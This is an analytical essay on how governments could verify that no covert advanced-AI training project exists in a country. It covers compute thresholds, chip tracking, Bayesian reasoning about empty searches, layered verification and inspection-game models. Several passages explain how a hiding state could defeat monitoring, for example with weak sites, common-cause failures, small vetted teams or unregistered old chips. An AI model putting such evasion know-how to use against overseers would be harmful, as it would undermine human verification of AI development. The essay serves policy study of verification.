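# Proving that no advanced AI system exists in a country: how much confidence is possible, and how much is enough

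## What exactly would have to be shown absent?

An advanced AI system is a very large neural network that can write software, answer scientific questions or carry out long tasks with little help. It consists of billions or trillions of numbers, called weights, which a computer adjusts in a process called training until the network can do these things. Training the most capable systems takes weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips. Some researchers fear that later systems will help people attack computer networks or build biological weapons, or will escape human control, and several groups have drafted international agreements that would cap or halt the development of such systems. A government that held back its own companies under such an agreement would want to know that its rivals had done the same, including at undisclosed sites. It would have to judge whether a covert project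 existed, meaning an AI development effort that a state or group hides from those entitled to know of it.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, expect every party to want that assurance about every other, and their draft lets the United States and China check on each other by their own means. The parties would need the same assurance about states that did not join. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Each party's own ministries and legislature also have to be satisfied. An honest government also wants a clean finding about itself, because without one its rivals may keep treating it as a cheat.

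Inspectors could not check the claim "There is no advanced AI in that country" as it stands. Someone must first define what they should look for, the minimum size or capability that would count, the territory covered and who controls it, and the period the claim applies to.

### Fixing the claim

What has to be shown absent could be a trained model. But a trained model is a set of files that anyone who holds it can copy, so no search of a country could rule out a copy on some storage device. Such a search would also come after the model had been trained and possibly copied. In *Proving the Negative*, an essay on what arms control can teach AI policy, Daley (2026) writes that a regime that catches a training run only after someone has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning".

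A training run is easier to look for because it draws power, ties up chips and requires coordination, all of which can leave evidence before the model is complete. But once the run ends, the same chips may be used to serve ordinary customers.

That leaves the hardware, which persists and can be counted. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) starts from the principle that any capacity large enough to violate an agreement must be under control. Under this rule, the owner of a large unregistered cluster is in violation even if they never trained anything forbidden. But a finding about hardware supports a broader conclusion. If a country held no sufficiently large unmonitored hardware all year, and monitoring of the rest worked, then no covert run took place on its soil that year. This does not rule out a model that somebody trained earlier or stole from abroad.

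The claim that a country has no advanced AI system needs to specify a minimum size. Without one, it is false nearly everywhere, because students train small networks on laptops. The minimum also largely determines how hard the search will be, because smaller projects leave fewer traces.

Organisations can rent computing capacity in other countries, so a finding about Chinese soil would not cover every machine that Chinese organisations use. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* describes new American restrictions aimed at Chinese organisations that rent capacity abroad. A private group might also run a project without its own government's knowledge, so the government's sincere denial would prove little. Daley distinguishes a hidden cluster, which has to be detected, from a run spread across several firms or jurisdictions, which has to be added up because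 each part may stay below the limit while the total exceeds it.

The period matters because chips can arrive the day after inspectors leave, and because a cluster of a given size can perform more operations in a longer period. A claim with all four parts might be that between 1 January and 31 December 2027 (dates chosen for illustration), nobody in country X, and nobody acting for its government elsewhere, carried out an undeclared training run of more than 10^24 operations. This may still be very hard to establish, but everyone can agree on what would refute it.

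### Why compute stands in for capability

That example counts operations, but people fear capability. No instrument can measure a model's abilities from outside a building, and Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous ones. Proposals therefore measure compute instead, meaning the hardware and operations used to train or run AI systems. Operations are counted in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on real numbers, and the size of a training run is its total in FLOP. FLOP per second is a different quantity that measures speed, and some proposals limit that as well. Analysts express hardware in H100-equivalents, each being the amount of hardware that matches a single Nvidia H100, a widely used data-centre chip. A compute threshold is the quantity of compute above which an agreement forbids or regulates an activity.

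Simple arithmetic connects the hardware to the run:

total FLOP = number of chips × FLOP per second per chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds

An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations per second at a precision common in training. For illustration, the table assumes a developer achieves 40% of that speed.

| Cluster | Time to reach 10^22 FLOP | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
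| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 H100s | 18 days | 5 years | about 500 years |
| 1,000 H100s | 7 hours | 29 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 H100s | 42 minutes | 3 days | 9 to 10 months |

So a limit on hardware implies a limit on runs only once somebody fixes the period.

Compute is attractive to a verifier because the chips are expensive and specialised, and few firms can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, that the Dutch firm ASML alone builds the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines needed for the most advanced ones, and that three companies supply the high-bandwidth memory. An inspectorate that watched those firms could count new chips at the source. But progress in AI also depends heavily on ideas, which nobody can count in this way.

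Training compute is a weak stand-in for capability because better algorithms and data let developers get more capability from the same number of operations. A threshold that looks safe when diplomats agree on it will therefore permit stronger models later. Daley adds that some recent systems improve by computing for longer while they answer, without a new training run. He calls training compute "a feasible warning indicator, not capability itself". A finding that no training run exceeded the threshold is evidence that no dangerous system exists only while the threshold still tracks the danger, so somebody has to keep checking that it does.

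### What the proposed agreements would forbid

Scher and colleagues belong to the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which regards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, as a threat to human survival. In their November 2025 draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Smaller runs would need neither. The coalition would also ban any concentration of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

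These limits are low. Scher and colleagues cite estimates that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, so the ban would cover new runs on the scale of models that anyone could already download in 2025. They argue for caution because a threshold set too high could be disastrous and nobody knows where "too high" begins. They think the scheme would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but acknowledge that the political will does not exist.

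Under the draft, an inspectorate would have to show that several things are absent. It would have to rule out large runs and also half a million dollars' worth of chips in an ordinary building, which is far harder. How small a site a search can find is a separate, empirical question. The draft would also prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence, including work on better algorithms. Such research may not need a large cluster, and even a perfect count of the world's chips would not reveal it.

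*AI 2040: Plan A* is a detailed scenario that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a forecast. In it, the American and Chinese governments act decisively to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Participants in the online discussion of its announcement describe the plan as letting computing capacity keep growing while the governments hold back algorithmic progress. If that reading is right, a large data centre would not be suspicious in itself, and inspectors would have to establish what was running inside it. One participant also observed that the two governments could probably build covert projects with more compute and knowledge than any outsider, which would make the main signatories the main suspects.

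Other proposals set higher thresholds, from about 10^25 to 10^27 FLOP, or ten to a thousand times MIRI's ceiling. The choice of threshold changes what counts as a covert project. On the assumptions in the table, a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s could cross MIRI's ceiling in three days but would need about eight years to reach 10^27 FLOP. A higher threshold makes absence easier to show, but proof of absence then gives less assurance because more dangerous work may be legal below the threshold.

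### Declarations, monitoring and verification

Most agreements of this kind would begin with declarations, in which each state lists its relevant sites and chips. A declaration can be correct without being complete. If a state declares ten data centres, and inspectors visit all ten and find exactly what the list describes, the declaration is correct. It is still incomplete if the state has an eleventh site that it did not declare, and checking the listed sites cannot rule that out.

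Evidence that the list is complete has to come from outside it, for example from a total to compare it with. Koopmanschap and Barten cite work in which Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Much of the remaining 4.5 million belongs to smaller known companies, so the gap is not evidence of cheating, but it could include chips in hidden facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten also argue that the task is in one respect easier than it looks, because if the parties tracked every new chip from the factory onwards, they would need to find the hidden stock only once, when the agreement began.

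Monitoring means collecting observations, such as satellite images, chip registers and inspectors' reports. Verification means judging from those observations and other evidence whether a party is keeping to the agreement. Better monitoring helps that judgment but does not determine it. Daley recalls that in early 1963, during negotiations over a complete ban on nuclear tests, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Each figure reflected how much doubt a government was willing to accept, and neither came from a seismologist. A treaty later that year left out underground tests. Verification is usually called adequate when a government can accept the doubt that remains.

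### Why some doubt always remains

"No covert project exists in country X" is a universal negative that covers every building in the country and every month in the period. A single discovery would refute it, but finding empty buildings proves it only if inspectors have searched everywhere, at all the relevant times, with methods that never miss. This is possible in a small closed space, such as when checking that there is no elephant in a room. A country is too large, and its contents move. Inspectors will leave some places unvisited and may not recognise what they see in others.

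A search can still supply strong evidence. A large project should leave traces, so if competent people look for them and find none, the project is less likely to exist. How much less likely depends on the detection probability, which is the chance that the search would have found a project of the stated size if there were one. If a search would almost certainly have exposed a cluster of 10,000 chips, finding nothing is good evidence that no cluster of that size exists, but it may be nearly worthless as evidence against a cluster of 16. The claim should therefore specify a minimum size from the start.

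Before a search, a government assigns some prior probability to a covert project. If the search finds nothing, the government can use Bayes' rule to calculate the residual probability that a project exists from that prior and the chance that the search would have detected one. Searches can also produce false alarms, which are signals of a project where none exists. Daley writes, "We will not prove the negative", and would settle for catching consequential cheating early enough to respond to it.

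### Where diplomacy stands

No binding agreement to limit advanced AI was in force in early October 2026, and Washington and Beijing have not announced one since then, though they have begun to talk. China's commerce ministry said the first exchange took place during the September round of trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that, after President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington that month, the White House said a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November. A Taiwanese report, udn's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, gives November 27 as the date of the next round.

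US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a modest agenda in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026): an exchange of practices for testing models before release and a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents. Neither measure would require a state to show that anything is absent.

Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that the understanding appears in no written statement from the talks. TechRadar found no public explanation from either government of how anyone would monitor compliance.

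Neither government has shown much interest in a cap. Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Senior Chinese advisers have rejected calls from the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI to slow AI development, though DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı* reports that they favour cooperation with the United States on safety. At the start of December, the two presidents were days away from their fourth meeting of the year, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

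## How much should a search that finds nothing reassure us?

Suppose a government is judging 1,000 countries that look alike to it, and 200 of them have a covert project of the size it cares about. Inspectors search every country with a method that finds such a project 90% of the time, so they find 180 projects and miss 20. If the method never raises a false alarm, they also find nothing in the 800 countries that have no project. Of the 820 searches that find nothing, 20 are in countries with a project. A government that knows only that the search of one country found nothing should put the probability that the country has such a project at 20/820, or about 2.4%.

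Bayes' rule gives the same answer for any prior probability p and detection probability d:

residual probability = p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

The numerator is the chance that a project exists and the search misses it. The denominator is the chance that the search finds nothing, p(1 − d) + (1 − p), which simplifies to 1 − pd. If d rises to 99% in the example, inspectors miss 2 projects instead of 20, and the residual probability falls to 2/802, or 0.25%. The table gives results for other illustrative values.

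| Prior probability | d = 10% | d = 50% | d = 90% | d = 99% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 4.5% | 2.6% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| 20% | 18.4% | 11.1% | 2.4% | 0.25% |
| 50% | 47.4% | 33.3% | 9.1% | 1.0% |

An empty search multiplies the odds that a project exists by the search's miss rate, 1 − d. Prior odds of 1 to 4, a probability of 20%, become 1 to 40 when d is 90% and 1 to 400 when d is 99%. Raising d from 90% to 99% therefore cuts the remaining odds by a factor of ten, while raising it from 50% to 59% only lowers the remaining probability from 11.1% to 9.3%.

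Real searches produce false alarms. Inspectors would normally investigate each alarm until they had either confirmed a project or explained the signal. If they always succeeded, the formula would hold for the search and follow-up combined. If a signal remained unexplained in 10% of the innocent countries, the search would find nothing in only 720 of them, and the residual probability in the example would rise slightly, to 2.7%.

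Both p and d must refer to the same minimum size of project.

### "Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence"

Many people, including scientists, would object to this reasoning with the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence." Donald Rumsfeld, then the US defense secretary, used it when no weapons of mass destruction turned up in Iraq after the 2003 invasion.

The slogan is false as a general rule. Econlib reproduces a short proof by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI. The probability of a project before the search is the average of its probability after a find and its probability after an empty search, weighted by the chance of each result. So if a find would raise the probability, an empty search must lower it. In the example, there is an 18% chance of a find, which would make a project certain, and an 82% chance of an empty search, which would leave a 2.4% probability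 of a project. The weighted average is 20%, the prior.

The philosopher Elliott Sober has analysed absence of evidence using the Law of Likelihood. Under this principle, an observation favours one hypothesis over another if it is more probable under the first, and the ratio of the two probabilities measures how strongly. If a search has probability d of detecting a project that exists, it has probability 1 − d of missing it. The search is certain to find nothing if there is no project, so an empty result favours absence by a ratio of 1/(1 − d). That ratio is 10 when d is 90%, and 1.01 when d is 1%. The slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is exactly right only when d is zero, though it is close to right for any search that had little chance of success.

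Sober's main example is the fossil record. If a fossil intermediate between two living species is evidence that they share an ancestor, then failing to find one must be evidence against shared ancestry. But that evidence can be very weak, because few organisms fossilise and people find few of those that do. He also discusses a fisherman whose net has holes too large to catch small fish. Catching no small fish is no evidence that the lake has none, because he would catch none either way. A survey of large power connections would likewise miss a 16-chip cluster, so finding nothing would be no evidence that no such cluster exists.

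Sober also points out that people who fail to observe one thing usually observe something else, and that they should reason from the fuller description. An inspector who reports "no cluster found" may have seen an empty hall with new cooling equipment. The inspector should then compare how probable that observation would be with and without a project, rather than use the ratio 1/(1 − d).

### Combining several searches

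A government would use several methods, which together can find more projects than one good method, even if each is mediocre. Suppose, again as an illustration, that satellite analysis, chip records and intelligence reports each independently find 60% of covert projects. Together they miss 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 6.4% of projects and find 93.6%. If all three find nothing, a 20% prior falls to 1.6%.

This multiplication is valid only if the methods fail independently. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a single cause defeats all three, which engineers call a common-cause failure. For example, the state may have a source inside the organisation that coordinates them. Together, the methods then miss 10% of projects for that reason and 6.4% of the remaining 90%, or 15.8% in total. The residual probability rises to 3.8%, more than double the earlier figure.

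The comparison is a little unfair, since the common cause also lowers each method's own success rate from 60% to 54%. If each method still had a 60% success rate overall, all three would miss an existing system 13.3% of the time. The chance that a system exists after they find nothing would then be 3.2%, still twice what it would be if the methods failed independently.

Adding more methods would not solve the problem. Ten independent methods that each find 60% of projects would together miss only about one project in 10,000. But if there is a 10% chance that a common cause defeats every method, the search will miss at least 10% of projects however many methods it uses, and the residual probability cannot fall below 2.4%. A single search with a d of 90% would reach the same figure. After the first few methods, a government would gain more from working out what could defeat all of them than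 from adding another.

### Six layers against a hidden cluster

Proposals for AI agreements rely on this kind of redundancy. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper that had not been formally peer reviewed, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six "largely independent" layers of verification for AI work that uses thousands of chips over several months. They believe each layer could verify compliance by itself if fully implemented. Three involve hardware: security features inside the chips, devices that tap the traffic between chips, and sensors that measure quantities such as power draw. The other three involve people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

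Much of the hardware would monitor sites that inspectors already know about. A network tap can expose an unreported training run in a declared data centre, but inspectors can't attach one to a cluster they haven't found. For undeclared clusters, Baker and colleagues turn to chain of custody, in which inspectors check the location and ownership of random samples of chips from the factory until their destruction. They also turn to chips and servers that resist tampering and block forbidden work.

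All of these mechanisms work less well for chips made before the scheme began. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that existing chips would be a challenge for custody checks. They also describe locked chips as "only partly redundant" with the other ways of finding hidden clusters, because someone first has to find the chip factories and perhaps the older clusters. All three hardware layers could therefore miss a large stock of old chips that appears in no register.

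The personnel layers share a different weakness, which is that they depend on large projects employing many people who might talk. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's Gemini. A violator would weaken all three layers at once by using a small, carefully vetted and closely watched team, or by automating the engineering. Intelligence agencies depend less on staff talking than the other two layers do, because they can also intercept communications and break into networks.

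If each of the six layers independently found 60% of hidden clusters, together they would miss 0.4%, and finding nothing would lower a 20% prior probability of a hidden cluster to 0.1%. If the hardware layers always succeeded or failed together, and so did the personnel layers, the six layers would amount to only two searches. Those would miss 16% and lower the probability only to 3.8%, nearly 40 times as high. The success rates are invented for illustration, and the truth probably lies between the two results.

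Some of the dependence also helps the verifier. Baker and colleagues point out that a state trying to defeat the hardware checks would need people to tamper with chips or alter designs, and each of them could become a whistleblower. Defeating one group of layers can therefore make the other group more likely to succeed. Even so, "largely independent" overstates how separate the layers are when the task is only to find an undeclared cluster, and it would be safer to count them as two or three independent searches than as six.

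Baker and colleagues also argue that a violator needs to get past only one part of the system and will choose the weakest, so the chance of catching a violation is roughly the chance of catching it at that part. Excellent monitoring of declared data centres therefore can't make up for a poor search for undeclared ones. Baker and colleagues expect that violators will be able to get around the hardware layers until researchers have solved a long list of technical problems, so for now verification has to rely mainly on the layers that depend on people.

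### How veterinarians certify absence

Some professions routinely certify that something is absent. Countries that trade in livestock have to show that they are free of particular infections, and veterinary statisticians have worked on how to do this for about four decades. Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024) note in *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* that absolute proof is impossible here too. EU rules on the sheep disease classical scrapie have accordingly replaced the country status "free" with "negligible risk", according to the official *Evaluation of the application of Slovenia*.

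Before a disease survey starts, its designers have to define what counts as a case, the population, the period and the design prevalence. The design prevalence is the level of infection they assume would exist if the infection were present at all, and it plays the same role as the minimum size of a covert project. *Using scenario tree modelling for targeted herd sampling*, a paper on surveys for two cattle diseases in Switzerland, uses a design prevalence of 0.2% of herds, taken from the international animal health code.

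The rule of three is a shortcut for simple surveys. If a fraction π of herds is infected, the chance that n randomly chosen herds are all healthy is (1 − π)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives π ≈ 3/n. If vets test 1,500 random herds with a perfect test and find no infection, they can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.2% of herds are infected. The 95% is a detection probability, d, and the residual probability also depends on the prior. With a 20% prior, a d of 95% would leave a residual probability of 1.2%, not 5%.

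The rule of three shows why random inspection is a poor way to look for a covert AI project. If the project occupied one building in a million, for example, inspectors would have to visit 950,000 buildings to have a 95% chance of visiting the right one. They need leads from chips, electricity or people to narrow the search.

Most veterinary surveillance is also more complicated than a random sample. It combines laboratory surveys, slaughterhouse inspections and reports from farmers, each of which misses different cases. Martin, Cameron and Greiner (2007), in *Demonstrating freedom from disease using multiple complex data sources*, proposed using scenario trees to estimate how likely such a combination is to detect an infection. Meletis and colleagues call this the current reference method. A scenario tree assumes that the infection is present at the design prevalence. It then branches at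 every factor that affects whether an animal is infected or whether the infection is detected, with a probability on each branch. Multiplying the probabilities along each path that ends in a positive test, then adding the results, gives the chance that testing one animal or herd will reveal the infection. That chance and the number tested determine how likely the whole survey is to find it.

A tree for satellite monitoring might include, as illustrative figures, an 80% chance that a project needs visible equipment, a 90% chance that a satellite photographs it, a 50% chance that an analyst flags the image and a 70% chance that follow-up confirms the suspicion. None of these figures is below 50%, but multiplying them gives a detection probability of only about 25%.

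### A certificate of absence and what came after

*Combining information from surveys of several species* (Wahlström, Isomursu and colleagues, 2011) used a scenario-tree model to assess whether Sweden, Finland and mainland Norway were free of the fox tapeworm *Echinococcus multilocularis*. In people, the parasite causes a disease that kills more than 90% of untreated patients within ten years. The three countries required imported pets to be treated to keep the parasite out, and to justify those rules they had to show that they did not already have it.

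Wahlström and colleagues started from a 50% probability that each country was free of the parasite in January 2000, assumed that the parasite would infect at least 1% of foxes if it were present, and then went through ten years of records. Sweden had examined about 3,000 foxes, 3,000 rodents, 88,000 pigs and 207,000 wild boar without finding it. The pigs and boar added little evidence, because slaughterhouse inspectors and hunters were very unlikely to notice and report an infection. If the parasite had been present, Swedish boar inspections would have had at most a 3% chance per year of detecting it, and pig inspections less than 1%. Most of the evidence came from a few hundred foxes a year. The researchers concluded that at the end of 2009 Sweden was free of the parasite with 99% probability, and Finland and Norway with 98%.

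They then varied their assumptions. Lowering the prior probability of infection from 50% to 20% did not change the result for 2009, but lowering the design prevalence in foxes cut Sweden's probability of freedom to 95% at a prevalence of 0.5%, and to 54% at 0.05%. A rough calculation shows why. If we assume for simplicity that a test catches 80% of infected foxes, the 305 foxes that Sweden tested in 2009 had a 91% chance of revealing an infection at 1% prevalence, but only an 11% chance at 0.05%.

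The article came out on 11 February 2011. The parasite was first found in Sweden that same month, according to *A semi-automated magnetic capture probe based DNA extraction and real-time PCR method* (Isaksson, Hagström and colleagues, 2014). Tests on another 2,985 foxes then showed that it was established in three regions, at a prevalence of about 0.1%.

Strictly speaking, this did not refute the certificate, which concerned a prevalence of 1% at the end of 2009. The infection was ten times rarer than the survey's design assumed, and it was concentrated in a few places. The review *Parasites in the changing world* puts the overall prevalence in Swedish foxes at 1% or less, but in some small areas more than half of the fox droppings contained eggs. *Support for targeted sampling of red fox (Vulpes vulpes) feces in Sweden* describes a later search, around sites where researchers were trapping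 rodents, that found the parasite in all four regions studied, including two where nobody had known whether it was present. The review still listed Finland and mainland Norway as free of the parasite, so two of the three verdicts still stood.

Anyone certifying that a country has no covert AI project could make the same mistake. A 99% figure for large clusters may be sound but offer little reassurance if the real project is a tenth of that size.

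### When the thing sought is hiding

The veterinary methods have wide uses. *Quantitative evaluation of complex surveillance systems for pest and disease detection* applies them equally to invasive species, crop pests and wildlife. Biologists have a related method for deciding whether a species is extinct. A simple version assumes that people would go on seeing the species at a constant average rate for as long as it survived. If a 100-year record contains eight sightings, all in the first 60 years, the chance of that pattern in a species that survived throughout is 0.6^8, or 1.7%. (The record is an illustration.)

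This calculation requires earlier sightings, so it can't be used for a project that nobody has ever noticed. It could also mislead us about a known programme that a government claims to have closed. If the government had started hiding the programme better, the sightings could stop while the programme continued, and the assumption of a constant rate would be false.

Both methods treat the detection probability as fixed, whatever the target does. This works for the fox tapeworm or a rare bird, neither of which reacts to the search plan. But a state that is hiding a project can study the search and place the project where it expects inspectors to be least likely to find it.

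Suppose inspectors have a 95% chance of detecting a project at nine-tenths of the possible sites and a 20% chance at the rest. If the state chose a site at random, d would be 87.5%, and a 20% prior would fall to 3.0%. If it chose one of the weak sites, d would be 20%, and the prior would fall only to 16.7%. Inspectors who spread their effort so that every site had a 70% chance of detection would do worse on average, but the prior would fall to 7.0% wherever the state put the project. Unpredictable inspections also help, because the state cannot pick a safe site if it does not know where inspectors will go.

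Assuming that the state always picks the site where a search is least likely to succeed would be too pessimistic. A large project needs chips, power and engineers, which restricts where it can go, and the state may be wrong about which sites are hardest to search. The right value of d is therefore between the worst case and the average. A higher d also lowers p, because a state that expects to be caught has less reason to start a project.

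Past cases are also a misleading guide to d, because the historical record includes only the covert programmes that somebody eventually discovered. A success rate calculated from them omits every programme that stayed hidden, so it will be too high.

### The objection that the probabilities are made up

A sceptic could accept the algebra and still dismiss this reasoning because nobody can supply p or d for a secret programme. Veterinarians can measure how well their tests detect infection. Isaksson and colleagues ran their new test on droppings from 93 foxes that dissection had shown to be infected, and 82 tested positive, a detection rate of 88%. No inspectorate has a set of known covert AI clusters on which to try out its methods. On this view, an empty search may give a government a reason to relax, but it is not objective evidence, because its strength as evidence depends on a guess.

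The sceptic is right that a figure such as 2.4% would be falsely precise for any real country. But a government that refuses to write down any numbers still has to decide whether an empty search is good enough, and its decision will depend on some opinion about p and d.

One option is to use ranges. Suppose the probability that a system exists, before the search, is between 5% and 50% (p), and the probability that the search would find it is between 60% and 95% (d). If the search finds nothing, the probability that a system exists is then between 0.3% and 29%. This result is unwelcome but useful, because it shows that the search cannot settle the matter on its own.

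Analysts can also check which inputs matter, as Wahlström and colleagues did. Their prior stopped affecting the result only because years of good surveillance had outweighed it. For 2000, when Sweden had tested just 11 foxes, the probability that the country was free of infection was 53% with the original prior and 82% with a more optimistic one. A first search for covert AI projects might well produce as little evidence as Sweden had in 2000, and governments with different priors would then reach different conclusions.

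They may nonetheless be able to agree on what search would satisfy them. Turning the formula around gives the detection probability needed to bring a prior p down to a target r:

d needed = (p − r) / (p(1 − r))

| Prior probability | To reach 5% | To reach 1% | To reach 0.1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | no search needed | 81% | 98.1% |
| 20% | 79% | 96% | 99.6% |
| 50% | 95% | 99% | 99.9% |

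With a target of 1%, for example, a trusting government with a 5% prior needs a d of 81%, and a suspicious one with a 50% prior needs 99%. If inspectors can build a search with a d of 99%, the two governments don't have to agree on p. Inspectors could also follow Sober's approach and report only the ratio 1/(1 − d), which each government could apply to its own prior.

These replies help more with estimating p than d, which everyone still has to estimate. Uncertainty about d also makes finding nothing less reassuring. A government that thinks d is equally likely to be 99% or 50% should use the average, 74.5%, which lowers a 20% prior to 6.0%. That is about half the 11.1% that would remain if d were 50%, but 24 times the 0.25% that would remain if d were 99%, because nearly all missed projects are missed when the search is poor.

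Experiments could narrow the range. Baker and colleagues call for red-team exercises, in which experts try to defeat a proposed system. A government could go further and hide mock clusters on its own territory for analysts to find. By the rule of three, 30 successes in a row would support, at 95% confidence, a miss rate below about 10%. Supporting a d of 99% at the same confidence would take about 300 trials without a miss. The mock clusters would also have to be as hard to find as a real one.

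## How likely is a state to cheat?

If a search finds nothing, what a government should conclude depends partly on how likely it thought cheating was before the search. It can estimate this prior probability by working out what the other state would gain by cheating, counting how often states have broken comparable treaties, or asking forecasters.

Suppose a state gains B if it cheats and nobody finds out, loses C if somebody does, and gets zero if it complies. With a detection probability of d, the expected value of cheating is (1 − d)B − dC. Cheating therefore pays when

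d < B/(B + C)

For example, if the gain from cheating (B) is 10 and the penalty (C) is 5, a search must have a detection probability (d) above 67% to deter the state. If B is 100 and the penalty stays the same, d must be above 95%. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) derives the same condition for arms control agreements in general.

Only the ratio of B to C matters, so a harsher penalty can make up for a weaker search. If d is 50%, a state that stands to gain 100 by cheating would comply if it expected to lose more than 100 if caught. If d is 10%, that loss would have to exceed 900. But it's hard to threaten a large power with losses on that scale and be believed.

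The d in this inequality is the cheating state's own estimate of the probability that it will be caught and penalized. If it expects inspectors to find 90% of projects but other governments to act on only half of the findings, its d is 45%. Inspectors also have to find the violation in time. *Timely inspection and deterrence* models agreements that fail unless inspectors detect a violation within a critical period. A state that has already trained and copied a model may keep most of B after inspectors find the cluster.

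Nobody can measure B or C for a real government, and its own officials may disagree about both. The inequality is more useful for showing what would make cheating more or less attractive than for estimating the prior probability that a state will cheat.

### The inspection game

The inequality treats d as fixed, but inspectors decide how often to inspect, and they would rather not spend effort on a state that is certain to comply. Game theorists call this situation an inspection game. Avenhaus dates the first serious attempts to analyse such games to the early 1960s, when the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned studies of arms control inspections. *Inspection games*, a handbook chapter by Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (2002), builds on statistical hypothesis testing, in which someone decides from imperfect data whether a claim is true. In an inspection game, the inspected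 state also chooses its behaviour with the test in mind.

Avenhaus begins with ticket inspections on Munich's public transport. If inspectors checked every passenger, everyone would pay, and the checks would cost money without bringing in any fines. If inspectors checked nobody, passengers who cared only about money would stop paying. Neither situation is stable. In the stable outcome, called a mixed equilibrium, each side varies its behaviour unpredictably, at a rate that leaves the other side with nothing to gain by changing.

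A passenger is indifferent between paying and not paying when the chance of a check times the fine equals the fare. The transport authority is indifferent about checking when the fines it can expect from a check just cover its cost. So

share of passengers checked = fare / fine

share of passengers who don't pay = cost of a check / fine

In an invented example, a train fare is €3, the fine for not paying is €60 and each check costs €1.50. Inspectors then check 5% of passengers, and 2.5% of passengers travel without paying. Each side's rate depends on the other side's payoffs. Doubling the fare would double the checks but leave evasion at 2.5%, because evasion depends only on the fine and the cost of a check.

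Avenhaus reports that the real Munich figures roughly fitted the first formula. The second formula fitted less well, since the city treasurer complained that inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus attributes this partly to habitual fare dodgers recognising the inspectors.

In his arms control version, the cost of checking is the risk of a false alarm, which hurts both sides. If inspectors were sure that a state complied, they would stop verifying to avoid false alarms, and the state could then cheat safely. Some cheating therefore persists in equilibrium, at a rate x given by

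1/x = 1 + (H / F) × (d / a)

Here H is how much worse an undetected violation is for the inspectors' side than a detected one, F is how much a false alarm harms that side, and a is the probability of a false alarm. If, for example, H is 20, F is 1, d is 90% and a is 10%, then x is 1/181, or about 0.55%. The formula doesn't include the state's gain from cheating, but that gain determines how often the inspectors verify. The table keeps C at 5 and assumes that a false alarm also harms the state by 1.

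| State's gain B | How often inspectors verify | How often the state cheats |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 75% | 0.55% |
| 20 | 89% | 0.55% |
| 40 | 99% | 0.55% |
| 50 | 100% | 100% |

As the temptation grows, inspectors verify more often and the rate of cheating stays the same. Once B passes 44, even constant verification can't deter the state, and it always cheats. In this model, a government couldn't tell from a long record of compliance under heavy inspection how close the other state was to that point.

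It makes more sense to read x as the inspectors' uncertainty about a state whose reasoning they can't see than as a forecast. The 0.55% figure depends on each side knowing the other's payoffs, and no government decides at random whether to break a treaty.

Inspectors can do better by committing to a strategy in advance. Avenhaus shows that the state complies if inspectors always verify and credibly announce beforehand a test sensitive enough to make cheating unprofitable. Such a test produces more false alarms, and inspectors have to stay just as strict when the state seems honest.

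The result is similar when inspectors have a limited number of visits. In von Stengel's model, *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014), the state can count the visits. An inspector who commits to a random schedule keeps the state honest as long as visits remain, but after the last one the state can cheat freely. Without that commitment, the state's expected gain depends heavily on the number of visits. If a state wants to cheat once in 12 months, a visit in the same month always catches it, and the penalty equals the reward, then by von Stengel's formula it can expect 55% of the reward when inspectors have three visits and 10% when they have seven. In 1963, Moscow proposed a quota of three visits and Washington seven to check for nuclear tests, though the model doesn't account for the seismic evidence that tests leave.

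Officials have often complained that modelers like Avenhaus assume a state might cheat on a treaty it has ratified. He answers that nobody can show that compliance is in a state's interest without working out what the state would gain by cheating.

### Why better detection reassures twice

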